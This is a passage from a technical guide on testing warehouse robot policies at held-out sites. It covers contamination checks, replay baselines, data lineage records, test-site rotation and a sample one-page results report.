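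An operator can train a small classifier to name the warehouse in an image, using the eight training sites, and test it on images from later dates. Chance is 12.5%. The classifier will probably do much better, as networks did when naming the hospital an X-ray came from, so a high score isn't alarming in itself. The operator can then show it images from warehouse 8, which was held back for testing. If it assigns nearly all of them to warehouse 5, the two buildings may look alike and the test may be easier than it seems. But the classifier has to choose one of the eight training sites, so it can confidently pick warehouse 5 even if the buildings look different. The engineers should therefore compare the two buildings' images by eye. The check also can't show whether the policy uses the cues that the classifier found.

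As a baseline, an operator can build a lookup program that replays recorded actions, like the one He and colleagues compared with a diffusion policy, and run it in the same trials as the policy under test. Grachev, LaRocque and Moured (2026) built a strong version for the LIBERO benchmark in *How Much of Your VLA is kNN*. They stored about 137,000 moments from 1,693 demonstrations. At each step, the program compares the current images, arm position, instruction and recent history with the stored ones. It picks the 13 closest moments, at most one from each demonstration, and blends their actions, giving closer ones more weight.

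The program succeeded in 91.7% of trials without any policy training, compared with 97.7% for π0.5, the best of nine public vision-language-action models. On LIBERO-Plus, a version that changes things like the camera, layout and wording, it succeeded in 82.4% and beat seven of the nine. A good score for the baseline at warehouse 8 would therefore show that the trials there are too easy to distinguish a policy that generalizes from one that copies. It would not prove that the warehouse's data had leaked into training, because copying can still work after moderate changes.

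A low score is reassuring only if the program is well built. The success rate of Grachev and colleagues' program fell to 78.6% when it replayed only the single nearest demonstration, to 77.4% with a tenth of the demonstrations, and to 57.2% when it compared raw pixels. Before relying on a low score, an operator should check that its own program works well at seen sites.

Replaying movements in an unfamiliar building can also damage a gripper, so the engineers may want to test on recordings first. Grachev and colleagues define a score for this, called local action consistency:

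- *LAC* = 1 − (average squared difference from the nearest moments' actions) / (average squared difference from all stored actions for the same task)

A score of 1 means the most similar recorded moments had exactly the same actions as the test moment. A score of 0 means their actions were no closer than those of any other moment in the same task. The engineers could record a few demonstrations in warehouse 8, keep them out of training, and compare their score with the score at the training sites. Grachev and colleagues used the score to compare ways of encoding images. It correlated fairly well with the replay program's success (0.78) but couldn't reliably rank encodings of similar quality. Nobody has shown that the score works for comparing buildings.

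### Keep records of which data trained which policy

All four checks require the operator to have the training data, so they don't cover data that only a supplier holds. The operator also needs a record of where each policy came from.

*RoboLineage* (2026) describes open-source software that lets an engineer trace a checkpoint back to its training episodes and forward to its test results. Before training, the software freezes the list of chosen episodes in a "dataset lock". It then links the resulting checkpoint to that lock, to the policy that training started from and to the code version. Each record has a hash, a short string computed from its contents, so any later change is visible.

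To use such records for a holdout, the operator would add the site code to each episode and have the software reject any lock that contains a banned code. The software must also check every ancestor of the model. If version 7 descends from version 3, and version 3 trained on warehouse 8, then warehouse 8 is a seen site for version 7 too, even if the data for version 7 left it out. Hashes catch only exact copies, because recompressing a video changes its hash. Image matching is a better check for recompressed copies.

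A ban on training with a site's recordings should be a fixed rule. RoboLineage uses AI agents to judge whether recordings are good enough for training, and they admitted 2.1% of the 194 that experts had rejected. The paper calls this "leakage", though it doesn't involve test data. That error rate may be tolerable for judging quality, but a site ban only requires checking a list, which doesn't produce such errors.

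Bought or public data needs tracing as well. *Tracing the Roots* (2026) studied datasets for training language models and found test material from five benchmarks in 19 of them. Some of it got in indirectly, when a dataset's makers included another dataset that already contained it. The paper recommends tracing a dataset's sources before adding it, which takes much less work than scanning every example. A robot operator could ask the seller of a dataset for the addresses where the recordings were made. Tracing works only as far back as records were kept.

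### What it costs

The holdout keeps 4,000 of the operator's 12,000 episodes out of training. Because they come from four whole sites, the loss is worse than losing 4,000 episodes spread across all the sites. The study with hand-held grippers found that new places help more than extra recordings in old ones. The operator can get the four sites back by training a final model on all 12,000 episodes, as described below.

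Customers in the test buildings also have a fair complaint, because they supply no training data and so get robots less suited to their buildings. The operator can fine-tune a separate copy of the policy for each of them, as long as it never uses that copy, or anything derived from it, to develop the shared policy. The operator then has more versions to maintain and must switch the robots back to the shared policy for a few days whenever it runs a test.

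An operator with two or three buildings can hold out each in turn, but one with a single building has no site to hold out. *Moving Generality from Model to Modeler* (2026) split 24 public datasets about industrial equipment by physical unit, such as a bearing or an engine, so that no unit appeared in both training and testing. Where a dataset had no independent units, the paper held out whole operating conditions. An operator with a single building could likewise hold out one aisle together with its products. The result would support only claims about new conditions in that building.

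An operator can also hold back particular objects and conditions for testing. *EBench* (2026), a simulated benchmark, draws the textures, objects and instruction wordings for its tests from pools that training never uses. It changes the background, the object or the instruction separately, then all three together. A warehouse operator could lock away 40 products, two kinds of bin and an unusual lamp, never record them for training, and use them for tests in any building, seen or not. If the policy handles the new products but fails under the lamp, the engineers learn what to work on, which they couldn't tell from a single score in a new building. But a new building also differs in ways the operator didn't think to include.

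A site also stops being a fair test once the operator uses its results to improve the robot. If the operator retrains on the cold store's 40 failures, as developers do in the driving flywheels described in *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025), warehouse 11 becomes a seen site, and any score after its first one, 60%, is no longer fair. The operator should still fix the failures and retire the site from testing, because protecting a test doesn't justify leaving a customer with a robot that drops two bottles in five. Staging the same frosty packaging in a training warehouse keeps warehouse 11's recordings out of training, but the engineers have still used its results to choose what the robot practises, so warehouse 11 should then count as a validation site. An operator that signs several customers a year can replace retired test sites with new customers'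 sites.

Some contracts forbid the operator to take recordings out of the building. This makes the building a natural test site, because its data can never reach training. Before signing, the operator should ask for permission to run trials, take away the counts, and run the image check on a computer at the site. Customers with strict contracts may be unusual, for example because they handle medicines, so their buildings shouldn't be the only test sites.

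### Rotation, a final model and outside sites

With rotation, the operator moves some test buildings into training after each round and replaces them with new customers. This limits how far the policy can fit any one test building, and no customer's data goes unused for long. Once a building has been used for training, it can return to testing only if the operator retrains from an ancestor of the policy that never had its data, as leave-one-site-out testing does every time. Scores from successive rounds also aren't directly comparable, since the new buildings may be easier. The engineers can run the previous policy in the new buildings to measure the difference in difficulty.

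Training a final model on all the sites avoids most of the loss from leaving data unused. The engineers train a policy on eight of twelve warehouses, test it in the other four, then repeat the same training on all twelve and ship the result. The test score applies to the first policy, but the second will usually do at least as well in a new building because it has learned from more places. A training run can still go wrong, so the engineers should check the shipped policy for obvious faults at sites it was trained on. Its first fair test will come at the thirteenth customer's warehouse. For the next round, the engineers must return to the policy trained on eight warehouses, because the shipped one was also trained on the test buildings.

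An operator that tests at outside sites has no influence over which buildings are chosen. RoboColosseum's sites include offices, homes, libraries and factories in Singapore, Malaysia and China. Up to 30 full-time staff run the robots, and the organizers have pledged 10,000 hours of free testing to academic laboratories and partners. *RoboDojo* (2026) runs submitted policies on its own system and computes the scores itself, so developers can't misreport them.

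These services don't replace an operator's own test. RoboColosseum's Open Track shows which of two policies did better, but a customer needs to know how often the robot will succeed. Factories and homes may also have little in common with a cold store. Information from the test sites can also leak into training. Nguyen and colleagues publish the demonstrations they record at their test sites, so later models may train on them. RoboDojo uses published task layouts, which developers can copy and practise on. It also lets developers connect their own server, which must receive the test robot's camera images to choose the robot's actions. A developer could save those images and train on them unless the rules forbid it.

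For the operator with twelve warehouses, the best combination is probably a small holdout set aside now, a final model trained on all twelve, and a first-contact test at every new customer. The holdout gives the sales team a performance estimate for the thirteenth customer. After six more customers, the first-contact tests will have covered twice as many buildings as the holdout, and unlike the holdout, they test the policy the operator ships.

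### A one-page report

The operator can publish the results on one page like the one below. Medical checklists already include similar items on how test sites differ from training sites. An entry of "unknown" is more useful to a customer than a missing line.

| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | At least 80% of picks at the first attempt, without help, in the first week at a warehouse that supplied no data |
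| Policies | 5T, trained on eight warehouses (8,000 episodes); 5F, the shipped version, trained the same way on all twelve |
| Site used to choose versions | Warehouse 6 |
| Test sites | Warehouses 3, 8 and 11, one drawn at random from each kind before recording began |
| Earlier use of test sites | None |
| Overlap in the base model | Supplier confirms that 3 and 8 are absent; 11 unknown |
| Trial rules | 100 trials per site over four days and ten stations; 60-second limit; scorer did not train the policy |
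| 5T, before any local data | Warehouse 3: 90/100. Warehouse 8: 80/100. Warehouse 11: 60/100 |
| 5F, first contact | Warehouse 13: 74/100 |
| 5F, after 200 local episodes | Warehouse 13: 90/100, against 79/100 for the untouched policy in the same sessions |
| Retries and help at first contact | 9 picks after a retry, 11 with staff help, 6 failures |
| Safety violations | None confirmed; one trial under review because a camera failed |
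| Overlap checks | Nearest training site 14 km away; no matching images; site classifier finds no close match; replay baseline 31/100, 24/100 and 12/100 at warehouses 3, 8 and 11 |
| Customers who cancelled | One, after four days: 41/100 |
| Not tested | Night shifts; items over two kilograms |
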